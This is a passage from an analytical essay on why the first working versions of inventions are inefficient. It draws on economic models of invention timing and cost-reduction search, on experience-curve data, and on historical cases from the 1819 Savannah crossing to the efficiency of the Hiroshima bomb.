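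A prize can serve the same purpose. The *Daily Mail* offered a large sum for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and several teams competed for it as soon as the First World War ended. The prize did not reward carrying freight or keeping passengers comfortable, so each team had good reason to build an aeroplane that could cross and little more. Credit for a discovery can work similarly. Korzekwa thinks Theodore Maiman won the race to build the first laser partly because his rivals were working on designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right.

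### The value of waiting

A firm with no rivals has another reason to wait if it doesn't know what the innovation will be worth. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, and the owner can't get the money back afterwards. Today's estimate of the factory's value is 110, but in a year it will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal chances. If the owner builds now, the expected gain is 10. If the owner waits and builds only if the value turns out to be 180, the expected gain is 40, from an even chance of gaining 80. Ignoring interest and any income lost during the year, the owner should wait. If the value could still rise or fall by 70, waiting is better unless today's estimate is at least 170.

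Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out the general rule in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In the basic model, the value of the finished project, *V*, drifts up and down at random. The firm should invest when

*V* / *I* ≥ *β* / (*β* − 1),

where *β* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*β* = *r*.

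Here *σ* measures how much the value fluctuates in a year, *r* is the interest rate, and *δ* is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The firm gives up that income while it waits. In the standard example, *r* and *δ* are both 4 percent and *σ* is 20 percent, so *β* is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If *σ* is 40 percent, the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

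These margins would matter a lot to an investor, but less to a forecaster trying to place a first version within an order of magnitude. They are margins in value, and the margin in efficiency could be larger or smaller, depending on the price of fuel.

Competition reduces the margin, because a firm that waits for better information may lose the market to a rival. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled this in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two firms decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. If being first is better than being second, each firm wants to adopt slightly before its rival, which moves the first adoption earlier until the leader does no better overall than the follower.

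This usually stops short of Barzel's result because coming second is also worth something. Without rivals, a firm would wait to build the project that costs 100 until it was worth 200. If the follower's position is worth 30, a firm with a rival gains nothing by going first until the project is worth 130. It builds much sooner than it would without a rival, but the project is still worth more than it costs. That margin disappears if second place is worth nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when the advantage of going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date.

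A rival may also prefer to come second. *Better Late than Early* describes a market with two firms in which one enters early with a low-quality product, while the other keeps developing the technology and later sells a better one. The later firm makes more money, and competition does not eliminate the profits as it does in Barzel's race. This weakens the idea that everyone rushes to be first, but the first product on sale is still the worse one, and only one impatient builder is needed for it to appear.

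### Inventions that could have come sooner

All of these models assume that somebody has noticed the opportunity. If nobody has, a device can remain unbuilt for centuries after it becomes possible. To find out how common this is, the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, as the economist Alex Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Most could not, and Tabarrok concludes that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they are possible.

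Tabarrok's example is the aeroplane. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which Tabarrok regards as only slightly late. A delay of about fifteen years is short by historical standards, but it leaves time for components to improve beyond the minimum needed. If a critical component improves by 5 percent a year, its performance doubles in about fifteen years.

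The exercise depends on an AI model's judgement of what earlier people could have made, which is hard to verify, although Potter published his prompt and the full results. He also found some inventions that could have been made much earlier. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, quite late.

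The bicycle is probably the best-known candidate for an invention that came later than it could have. In 1817 Karl Drais demonstrated a two-wheeled "running machine", which the rider pushed along with his feet, and covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour. Pierre Lallement did not patent a bicycle with pedals in the United States until 1866, and a recognisably modern design with a chain and equal wheels went on sale in 1885. IEEE Spectrum points out that this was more than half a century after the locomotive, a much more complicated machine.

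Crawford (2019), a writer on the history of progress, reviewed the usual explanations for the bicycle's delay. Bad roads can't be the main one, since roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Competition from horses doesn't explain it well either, because a bicycle cost less to buy and didn't need feeding. A bicycle that would sell widely probably did need better metalworking and rubber tyres, but inventors could have started experimenting with wood and iron without them.

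The wrong model seems to have partly held inventors back. From the 1400s onwards, they imagined a human-powered vehicle as a four-wheeled carriage, often for more than one person, and such machines were too heavy. Drais himself started with four wheels. Crawford also thought that earlier societies had little spare wealth to support inventors or buy their products. Drais was a baron whose post left him time to tinker.

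The bicycle's late invention no longer surprises Crawford. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, published by The Roots of Progress, he attributes most of the delay to materials, manufacturing methods and the size of the market. He now measures delay only from the point when an invention is both technically possible and able to find buyers. After that, he considers a wait of several years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. A reader objected that such a flexible account is hard to disprove. The account also gives little support to the claim that people build things as soon as they can.

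Apparent delays in invention often shrink when someone examines the parts. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Crawford admits that he had described Drais's machine as wood and iron, both ancient materials, before someone told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential to reduce friction. By one analysis, Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque as the steam-driven toy of antiquity, so the toy doesn't show that the Romans could have had steam power. Showing that an invention was overdue requires checking every material and component, which few such claims do.

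John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 is a stronger counterexample. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the loom by hand for some five thousand years. In *Is innovation in human nature*, the economic historian Anton Howes argues that Kay added only some wood and string. He needed no special skill or scientific knowledge, and he applied the idea to wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Howes concludes that people often fail to innovate simply because it never occurs to them.

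Barzel's model suggests that Kay's shuttle may also have come late because inventors have little reason to race when they expect to keep little of the profit. Competitors copied the shuttle at once despite Kay's patent, and angry weavers drove him out of the country. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, another simple machine that seems to have come late, was so easy to copy that plantation owners made their own and deprived him of most of his royalties. This can't be the whole explanation, because a weaver could have profited from a better shuttle by making one for his own loom.

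Crawford treats invention as a random process that is likely to succeed sooner when the need is strong and there are many capable people. Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on overshoot. If one inventor has a 2 percent chance of success each year, the average wait is 50 years. With twenty independent inventors, each with the same chance, it is about two and a half. If the available components improve by 3 percent a year, they become about 4.4 times better in 50 years but only about 8 percent better in two and a half. Premise 2 should therefore hold best when many well-funded teams are pursuing the same obvious goal. Crawford believes this is now the usual situation, and that gaps of several decades have become rare or disappeared.

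However, a delay improves the first version of an invention only if the relevant components improve in the meantime and the inventor uses them. Wood and string were much the same in 1733 as they had been centuries earlier, so Kay gained little from the delay. Drais had better metalwork than a medieval carriage-maker, but his running machine still had no pedals, and others took about seventy years to turn it into a practical bicycle.

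## Why a first working design wastes so much

Acting promptly explains why builders tend to end up with a device that only just meets its binding requirement, but not why the device wastes so much of everything else. Premise 3, that a first working design is far from the best one, therefore needs its own support. Inventors may stop at the first design that works, give up other qualities to meet the binding requirement, or have to build with parts and skills developed for other purposes.

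### Stopping at the first design that works

Suppose inventors try designs at random, most of them fail, and the running costs of those that work range evenly from 0 to 1. If the inventors stop at the first success, the expected cost is 0.5. The number of failures before it makes no difference, as long as a design's cost has nothing to do with whether it works. To get a good design rather than a typical one, the inventors have to keep searching after they have succeeded. The best of *t* working designs has an expected cost of

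1 / (*t* + 1),

which is 0.5 after one draw, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after ninety-nine.

Each improvement halves the cost on average, but improvements become rarer as the cost falls. The next design has an even chance of beating the best so far when the best costs 0.5, but only a one in a hundred chance when it costs 0.01.

Whether a design is worth building may also depend on its cost. If nobody will run a device that costs more than 0.2, the first acceptable design costs 0.1 on average, half that limit. Random search can therefore land further below the limit than the small, steady steps of an established technology would.

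The first version looks so bad in this example because some designs cost almost nothing. If working designs cost between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, the first version typically costs only 1.5 times as much as the best. If costs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over three orders of magnitude, a typical first design costs about 32 times as much as the cheapest. Search explains why a first design is mediocre, but how much it wastes depends on how much working designs differ, which may vary a great deal between fields.

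Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, used random search to explain why goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. In the model, workers try new techniques from a fixed set and keep the ones that save money. Costs fall unevenly, slowly at first, and eventually stop falling. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, developed the idea by treating production as a recipe in which changing one step can affect the cost of others. Their simulations matched real cost data "for correctly chosen values" of the parameters, which is a fairly weak test.

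McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model enough to solve it. A technology has several components, and a change to any one of them affects the costs of *d* components, including itself. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new costs for the whole group it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls. After a large number of attempts *t*, the cost of the technology is roughly proportional to

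*t*^(−1/(*γd*)),

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Costs that range evenly from zero upwards correspond to a *γ* of 1.

This exponent depends on the number of interactions between components, not on the total number of components. Suppose *γ* is 1 and every component already costs a tenth of its maximum. A random change then improves an isolated component one time in ten, a group of two about one time in 50, and a group of three about one time in 220. To cut the cost by another factor of ten, inventors need ten times as many attempts in total if the components are independent, and a thousand times as many if each change affects three.

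Real components differ in how many others they affect. An inventor can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another one that affects it. The easiest route determines how fast the component improves. In the long run, the component that improves most slowly limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one bottleneck, costs may barely move for a long time and then drop sharply. In this model, a complicated device need not start out more wasteful than a simple one, but it stays wasteful for longer.

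In the model, costs fall by about 20 percent each time the number of attempts doubles if *γd* is about 3. This matches the typical drop that McNerney and colleagues cite for a doubling of cumulative production. But they had no separate measurement of *γ* or *d*, so the match doesn't confirm the model. They proposed testing it by comparing the number of interactions in different designs with how fast those technologies improved, but left that test to others.

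Some indirect evidence supports the prediction about complexity. Abhishek Malhotra, who studies how technologies improve, told Volts that earlier research had found slower improvement in technologies with many components that interact in complicated ways. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, also reports that small-scale technologies tend to get cheaper faster than large ones, based on a comparison of 41 technologies. That is weaker evidence, because a small technology can still have many interacting parts, as a smartphone does.

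Even a good fit to cost data would not show that search caused the fall in costs. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) shows that several mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. In Novikov's model, a learner meets situations at random and gradually masters them. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the learner's errors fall along the same kind of curve as costs do in the search models. So a factory that never changed its design could show the same pattern because its workers learned to deal with rarer and rarer faults.

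### Giving up everything else

The trade-offs Korzekwa describes help keep overshoot small and also explain waste. They can greatly reduce efficiency when meeting the binding requirement uses nearly all of the device's resources.

Suppose an aircraft can lift 1,000 kilograms of fuel, crew and cargo, and the fuel and crew for an ocean crossing weigh 950 kilograms, leaving 50 kilograms for cargo. If engineers increase the lift by 10 percent and the crossing takes no more fuel, the aircraft can carry 150 kilograms of cargo, so cargo per kilogram of fuel triples. A further 10 percent brings the cargo to 260 kilograms. Together, these two modest improvements raise efficiency more than fivefold, because all the extra lift goes to cargo.

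A first design found by random search would be mediocre in most respects, whereas one shaped by trade-offs would do well on the requirement it had to meet and badly on everything its builders could sacrifice. The early British gas turbine fits the trade-off explanation better, since it was very light for its power but burned a lot of fuel.

Builders also neglect things that they could have improved without making the binding requirement harder to meet. Korzekwa notes that the easiest way to show that a new principle works is to ignore most practical concerns, and that a crude version teaches people how to make a practical one. This kind of waste is easier to remove. If the builders of an engine didn't bother to insulate the boiler, somebody can do it the following week, but if they left the insulation off because the engine was already too heavy, they must first save weight elsewhere.

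### Parts and skills made for something else

The builders of a new device usually have to use materials, tools and parts that other industries developed for their own purposes. Slight mismatches can compound into a large loss. If power passes through ten parts in turn, and each transmits 80 percent of what a purpose-made part would, the device reaches only about 11 percent of the efficiency it would have with purpose-made parts. With five such parts, it reaches about 33 percent. Suppliers have little reason to develop better parts until enough people want the device, so the problem can last for years.

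Skills are often missing too. In *How learning by doing is done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied 27 problems that affected two new production machines during their first years in factories, and concluded that a form of learning by doing was apparently central to discovering the problems. People can gain this experience only once they have a machine to run.

A new technology may even lack a suitable building. When factories adopted electricity, replacing the steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit, according to the consultancy KPMG. The large gains came when firms redesigned their factories around unit motors, each driving a single machine. Even if the motors in the old and new factories were equally efficient, the old layout kept firms from getting their full benefit.

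If missing complements cause most of the waste, a device can improve greatly while its basic design stays the same. Rebuilding an early device to its original plans with modern materials and parts would test this. If the copy were still wasteful, the waste would come from the design, and search or trade-offs would be better explanations.

### How quickly costs fall afterwards

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time cumulative output doubled. Planners now use his formula for many products. In *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies it to future power plants, it takes the form

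*Y* = *aX*ᵇ.

Here *Y* is the average cost of a unit, *X* is the number of units produced so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* is a negative number. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2ᵇ.

If the first unit costs £100 and the learning rate is 20 percent, *b* is about −0.32. The cost falls to £80 after two units, £64 after four and £51.20 after eight. It is about £10.70 after ten doublings (1,024 units) and about £1.15 after twenty (about a million units). The second unit cuts the cost by £20, whereas an extra unit after the first thousand cuts it by about a third of a penny. Improvement per unit is therefore fastest at the start, although the percentage saved per doubling stays the same.

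The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Our World in Data. It fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt in four decades, a drop that would take about 25 doublings at a steady 20 percent.

Other products vary widely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated experience curves for 51 products, from chemicals and transistors to beer. The exponents imply that costs fell by about 5 percent per doubling of cumulative production for wind turbines and 86 percent for cars, though the car figure is based on performance instead of cost. The median is about 34 percent, and the middle half of the products lie between about 23 and 44 percent. Over ten doublings, a product at the lower end of that range would become about 14 times cheaper, and one at the upper end about 360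 times cheaper. If the gap between first and later versions varies this much, the gap between first versions and biology is unlikely to be uniform unless something else compensates.

The highest of these estimates are probably too high. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production. Their method gives large learning rates to products whose output grew slowly, such as milk. Chemicals also make up much of the sample. Like Rosenberg's list of innovations, the sample leaves out technologies that did not improve significantly.

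Some technologies have become more expensive. The construction costs of nuclear plants rose with cumulative capacity in the United States, Japan and West Germany from the 1970s to the early 1990s, according to Phenomenal World (2023). An ETH Zurich study described in GA Drilling's *Geothermal Has Been Getting More Expensive, Not Cheaper* found that the cost of geothermal plants rose by about 20 percent per doubling worldwide and by 53 percent in New Zealand, but fell by 18 percent in the United States. In the older data that Lafond and colleagues used, geothermal electricity became about 47 percent cheaper per doubling. Assuming a standard learning rate for a new technology is therefore risky. Another ETH Zurich group concluded that earlier projections for fusion power had assumed learning rates that were too optimistic, according to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables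 on cost*.

Learning doesn't seem to be fastest at the start either, when measured per doubling. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues divided the growth of technologies into formative, accelerating and steady phases. The learning rate rose between the first two phases in 35 of 49 cases. The rate at which costs fell over time rose in only 25 of 51, so the formative phase had no clear advantage on that measure. A slow start fits the search models of Muth and of McNerney and colleagues, in which costs follow the power law only after a period of slower progress. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that first versions are full of easy improvements.

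### What falling costs can prove

If a later engine does ten times as much work per pound of coal as the first one, the best possible engine must be at least ten times as efficient as the first. In general,

*E*(best design) / *E*(first version) ≥ *E*(later version) / *E*(first version).

Fast improvement is stronger evidence of a poor first design than slow improvement is. When a technology improves greatly within a few years, the materials and knowledge needed probably already existed or were within easy reach. Gains that take a century may depend on discoveries that the first builders could not have used.

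But most experience curves track prices or costs, which can fall without any change to the device. Suppose a machine costs £100 to make, of which £40 pays for materials and £60 for a share of the factory. If the factory makes ten times as many machines without spending more on buildings and equipment, each machine's share falls to £6 and its cost to £46. If the price of materials then halves, the cost falls to £26. The machine now costs 74 percent less to make but burns as much fuel as before.

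The link with production may also be a coincidence. If a product gets 10 percent cheaper every year for unrelated reasons while its cumulative output grows by 40 percent a year, the product will appear to have a learning rate of about 20 percent. Lower prices may also cause output to grow, because they can lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts that assumed a steady fall over time, even though the production-based forecasts used the true figures for future output.

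Physical measurements, such as the coal a power station burns per kilowatt-hour, are better evidence for premise 3 because they don't depend on wages or the price of coal. But we can't tell from them whether a gain came from better design, better parts or simply a larger plant.

### When theory comes before the device

The strongest reason to doubt premise 3 is that engineers don't choose designs at random. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and knowledge of earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes all three search models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

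Designers who could calculate the costs of ninety-nine working designs and build only the cheapest would start with an expected cost of 0.01, instead of the 0.5 expected from a random choice. A rough theory that ruled out only the most expensive nine-tenths of the designs would still reduce the average cost of the first version to 0.05.

This works only if the theory covers the resource in question. Designers may understand a device well enough to know that it will run, but not to predict how much energy it will lose to friction or leaks. Calculating also has to take less time or money than building. If a prototype takes an afternoon to build, its inventors may as well try it, but a mistake in a dam or a power station costs enough to justify years of analysis.

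Interactions between components limit what designers can calculate. Malhotra told Volts, for example, that nuclear plants are so hard to model from first principles that engineers discover many things only once they have built one. When the parts hardly affect one another, engineers can calculate or test each one separately and combine the results.

Even with good theory, a designer may lack the necessary materials and must still make trade-offs. They may know exactly which alloy an engine needs decades before anyone can make it. People may also have to build worse designs before they can reach some good ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved towards set goals. The most complex designs could appear only after designs of intermediate complexity had.

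Designers also need a reason to avoid waste from the beginning. The makers of the first nuclear weapon needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had very little of the necessary material. Korzekwa thinks that without these constraints they would probably have built at least one crude test device first. Their theory was far from complete, since they disagreed widely about the yield and some expected the bomb to fail. The weapon they built was practical, but by 1960 there were weapons that released about a thousand times as much energy for their mass.

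## What the historical record shows

Korzekwa supports his claim about first versions with five examples: the first steamship, telegraph cable and aeroplane to cross the Atlantic, the first attempt to cure a patient with purified penicillin, and the first laser. His one-sentence descriptions hold up fairly well, but some of these technologies did their task by a wider margin, or were more useful, than he suggests. Adding the incandescent lamp, the transistor and the atomic bomb makes a sample of eight.

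### Three Atlantic crossings

Korzekwa writes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic using steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship. This is true of the American ship *Savannah*, which took about 29 days to reach Liverpool in 1819, when a fast sailing packet could make the eastward passage in about three weeks. The *Savannah* was itself a sailing ship with an auxiliary engine, which ran for only about an eighth of the voyage. Its owners failed to sell it as a steamer, and the engine was soon removed.

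Two ships that steamed to New York in April 1838 arguably have a better claim to the first steam crossing. The *Sirius* took 18 days and arrived with very little coal. The *Great Western* arrived the next day after 15 days at sea, with about 200 tons left. Both were much faster than sailing packets, which usually needed more than a month to go west. The *Sirius* was a borrowed Irish Sea steamer at the limit of its range, whereas the *Great Western* was designed for the ocean. The first steam crossing was therefore slow and nearly useless, fast but barely feasible, or fast with coal to spare, depending on which ship counts as the first.

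Korzekwa says that the 1858 telegraph cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, stopped working for long periods, and failed after three weeks. The operators' diaries, published in History of the Atlantic Cable's *Messages Carried by the 1858 Atlantic Telegraph Cable*, largely confirm this. Queen Victoria's greeting to President Buchanan was about 600 characters long, and the operator in Ireland took about fourteen and a half hours to send it, from 4.15 one afternoon to 6.48 the next morning. He had stopped after two hours for repairs without signalling that more was to come, so the station in Newfoundland forwarded only the opening.

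Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* gives the more familiar figure of sixteen and a half hours for the Queen's 98-word message, and ten hours for the President's 143-word reply. On these figures, the cable carried between 6 and 14 words an hour. Test signals first crossed on 10 August. On 18 August neither station could read a word from the other, and the last readable words arrived on 1 September.

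But the cable did have some practical value. On 31 August the British government used it to tell two regiments in Canada not to return to England, because the crisis in India had passed. According to a note in the published diaries, the two orders saved £50,000, about a seventh of the £350,000 that American Heritage gives as the project's expected capital cost. The government kept the savings, though, and the company had not yet opened the line to paying customers. On 30 August its American promoter, Cyrus Field, telegraphed that people were urging him to send their messages and asked when business would begin. Field learned from the last complete message from Ireland that the directors were on their way to arrange it.

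The cable was barely feasible as a reliable link, but it greatly increased the speed of messages. A dispatch by land telegraph and fast steamer took perhaps twelve days, so even the Queen's message arrived about 17 to 20 times faster than it would have by sea. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts this as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Much of the cable's unreliability was avoidable. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, drove it with induction coils at around 2,000 volts, which burned through flaws in the insulation. The physicist William Thomson later judged that a small battery and a sensitive detector would have kept even this imperfect cable working.

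Later cables carried messages much faster. History of the Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* lists 6 to 8 words a minute for the cable of 1866, about 25 to 80 times the pace of the two state messages in 1858. By 1898, long cables with automatic senders reached 40 words a minute, roughly 170 to 400 times the 1858 pace. On a logarithmic scale, most of the improvement came in the first eight years.

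Korzekwa cites the first non-stop transatlantic flight, by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in 1919, as a feat that "just barely" succeeded. They took the shortest reasonable route, from Newfoundland to Ireland, and crash-landed. But they crashed because the green field they had chosen turned out to be a bog, not because they had run out of fuel. Brown said that in better weather they could have gone on to London, more than 400 miles farther. If so, the aircraft had about a quarter more range than it needed.

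The flight carried some letters but no passengers, and its main reward was the *Daily Mail* prize. Regular passenger service across the North Atlantic by aeroplane began twenty years later, in 1939. The first crossing showed that an aeroplane could fly far enough, but it had almost no practical value for an airline, because passengers also needed a reasonable chance of arriving on time and alive.

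### Four devices that worked in a new way

Korzekwa's penicillin example is Albert Alexander, an Oxford policeman with a severe infection. In February 1941, Howard Florey's team gave him almost all the purified penicillin they had. He improved within days, and the team recovered the drug from his urine to use it again. Then the supply ran out, and he died in March. His treatment fell short of the feasibility threshold, so the first version of the cure was the treatment of the next patients who recovered. The team had to choose them partly because they needed less of the drug.

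Penicillin had already worked in Sheffield in 1930, when Cecil Paine cured eye infections with a crude extract of the mould. Treating an eye takes far less penicillin than treating a whole body, so the drug was good enough for eye infections a decade before it was good enough for Alexander. Korzekwa blames the ten-year delay largely on scepticism and confusion about penicillin's properties, and notes that Fleming, who discovered it, thought it suitable only for surface infections. The yield from each litre of culture then rose roughly a thousandfold in twenty years, but the drug was of practical value much sooner, and Allied armies had large stocks by the Normandy landings of 1944.

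Theodore Maiman's laser of May 1960 fired pulses of red light from a ruby rod inside a flash lamp. According to Korzekwa, its spot was too dim to photograph for publication. He also reports that the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser appeared. Fifteen years at that pace is 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. A very bright laser can still waste most of the electricity it uses, so these figures don't measure efficiency. The first laser had little practical value, but within 18 months surgeons had successfully used a laser on an eye.

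Thomas Edison's carbon-thread lamp of October 1879 burned for about half a day, by the usual account. People had made filaments glow for decades before that, but the lamps burned out too quickly or used too much current. A practical lamp had to last longer, and the 1879 lamp only just began to meet that requirement. Twenty years later a good carbon lamp lasted for hundreds of hours. Efficiency had improved much less, from roughly 2 or 3 lumens per watt in the early 1880s to 3 or 4 around 1900. The large gains in efficiency came when manufacturers replaced carbon with tungsten. The early lamps were wasteful by later standards, but someone who compared them only with the lamps of 1900 might have concluded that they were nearly as efficient as they could be.

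In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories made the first transistor by pressing two gold contacts against a piece of germanium. Its power gain was about 18, well above the gain of one that an amplifier must exceed. It was also efficient in one respect, because it did not need the constantly heated filament of the vacuum tubes it competed with. But it was noisy, delicate and hard to reproduce, and the first products, such as hearing aids, took about five years to appear. By 1967, manufacturers were putting hundreds of transistors on a chip.

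### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon brings together enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb did this by firing a 55-pound piece of uranium down a gun barrel at an 85-pound piece (Nuclear Museum, *Little Boy and Fat Man*, 2014). Neither piece could sustain the reaction alone. The reaction then heated the uranium so violently that it blew apart, ending the reaction before most of the atoms could split.

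*Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows how to calculate the fraction of uranium wasted in the Hiroshima bomb. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kilotons, the energy of 17,000 tons of TNT. The bomb released about 15 kilotons, so about 0.88 kilograms underwent fission, or about 1.4 percent of the 64 kilograms of uranium it contained. Wellerstein rounds this to 1.3 percent, and the museum gives 1.38 percent. More than 98 percent of the uranium, which was extremely scarce, added weight but released no energy.

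The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to crush a plutonium core, and about 15 percent of its 6.2 kilograms of plutonium underwent fission. The museum calls it ten times as efficient as the Hiroshima bomb. The device that the Americans tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima, was the same type as the Nagasaki bomb. The first nuclear explosive was therefore of the more efficient type, and the well-known figure of 1.4 percent is for the second, the Hiroshima bomb.

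The builders of the uranium bomb accepted a very wasteful gun design because it was simple. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, the historian Roger Meade describes the laboratory's most daunting technical problem as turning limited amounts of uranium and plutonium into combat weapons. A gun would not work for plutonium, so the laboratory developed the harder implosion method instead. The uranium gun was reliable enough to use without a full test. A more efficient design could have stretched the uranium supply over more bombs, but it would have been harder to get right.

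The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium much more efficiently, but this made little difference to the energy released per kilogram of the whole bomb. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kilograms and released 0.0034 kilotons per kilogram, while the Nagasaki bomb weighed 4,700 kilograms and released about 0.0043. The Nagasaki bomb's explosive lenses weighed about 2,400 kilograms, and its outer case another 1,400.

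The first atomic bombs released much less energy per kilogram than later weapons. Wellerstein cites the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who gave 0.1 kilotons per kilogram as the best figure for pure fission warheads and about 6 for thermonuclear ones, which get part of their energy from fusion. These are about 30 and 1,800 times the Hiroshima bomb's figure. Most of the thousandfold gain that Korzekwa reports for the years to 1960 must therefore have come from adding fusion, not from refining fission bombs. The Hiroshima bomb's inefficiency relative to the best later versions is about 60 times greater if thermonuclear weapons count as the same technology than if they count as a new one.

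Later weapons were not always more efficient. Taylor's lowest figure for a fission warhead, 0.0005, is about a seventh of the Hiroshima bomb's. Small tactical weapons had to be portable, and Wellerstein finds that their designers usually accepted less explosive power per kilogram to reduce total weight.

The first nuclear bombs were nevertheless far more powerful by weight than anything they replaced. The Hiroshima bomb was about 3,400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and would have matched it even if only 0.0004 percent of its uranium had fissioned. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains that nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that even the "lousiest" possible nuclear weapon would be more explosive than any chemical one.

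However, the first nuclear bombs cost somewhat more than TNT for the same explosive energy, even without counting development. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an additional bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT and about $5,600 for the equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate. Spreading the development cost over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure to about $111,000 a ton.

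AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence for these costs is weak. The price of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot whether he knew what the bomb cost. The prices of conventional explosives date from around 1920 and exclude the bomb casings. These figures could easily be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

The atomic bomb's military value came mostly from reducing the number of flights needed. Matching the Hiroshima explosion with TNT would have taken about 3,400 flights, each carrying the bomb's weight in TNT. An air force pays for aircraft, crews and time as well as explosives, so the bomb could be valuable without being cheap per ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* roughly estimates that, for the same number of deaths, the wartime bombs and their development cost about as much as firebombing, and that nuclear bombs were about ten times cheaper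 by 1950.

The same essay suggests why no weak, cheap nuclear weapon came first. Making one weaker or less reliable doesn't save much money, because the builder still needs enough fissile material for a chain reaction. Maiman's rivals could attempt a weak laser for the price of some laboratory equipment, but even a weak bomb required factories to produce its fuel. After that investment, there was little point in stopping at a demonstration.

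Fermi's reactor, a crude demonstration of the principle behind the atomic bomb, produced about half a watt on its first day in 1942. This fits the usual pattern, in which the first version barely works. The bomb is an exception only if the task is to make a nuclear explosion. That definition is sensible, because the sponsors wanted an explosion, but it means the exception depends partly on where the history starts.

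### The eight cases compared

| First version | Margin on its task | Later performance | Practical value at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Savannah*, 1819 | Small: crossed mostly under sail | *Great Western* took about half as long, 19 years later | Very low |
| Atlantic cable, 1858 | About 17 to 20 times faster than ships, but worked for only three weeks | 25 to 80 times more words per hour after 8 years; 170 to 400 times after 40 | Low, but saved £50,000 |
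| Alcock and Brown, 1919 | Perhaps a quarter more range than needed | Regular passenger service after 20 years | Very low, apart from the prize |
| Purified penicillin, 1941 | None: the supply ran out | Roughly 1,000 times more per litre of culture after 20 years | None for the patient; high within three years |
| Maiman's laser, 1960 | Produced a beam, but a dim one | About a billion times greater intensity after 15 years | Very low; medical use within 18 months |
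| Edison's carbon lamp, 1879 | Small: burned for about half a day | Perhaps 1.5 times the light per watt and a far longer life after 20 years | Low; on sale within a few years |
| Transistor, 1947 | Power gain of about 18, where more than 1 is enough | Hundreds on one chip after 20 years | Low; in hearing aids after about five years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 3,400 times TNT by weight; roughly equal by cost | Best fission warheads about 30 times better by weight, best thermonuclear ones about 1,800 times | Very high |

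Low initial value is the most consistent result. It holds clearly in six cases, partly for the cable, and not at all for nuclear weapons. Large later improvement is also common, but the measures are too different to give a typical ratio. They include a billionfold rise in a laser's intensity and a halving of a ship's crossing time. Only some of the figures measure efficiency, which can improve much less than other qualities. The lamp's lifetime, for example, increased enormously while its light per watt rose modestly.

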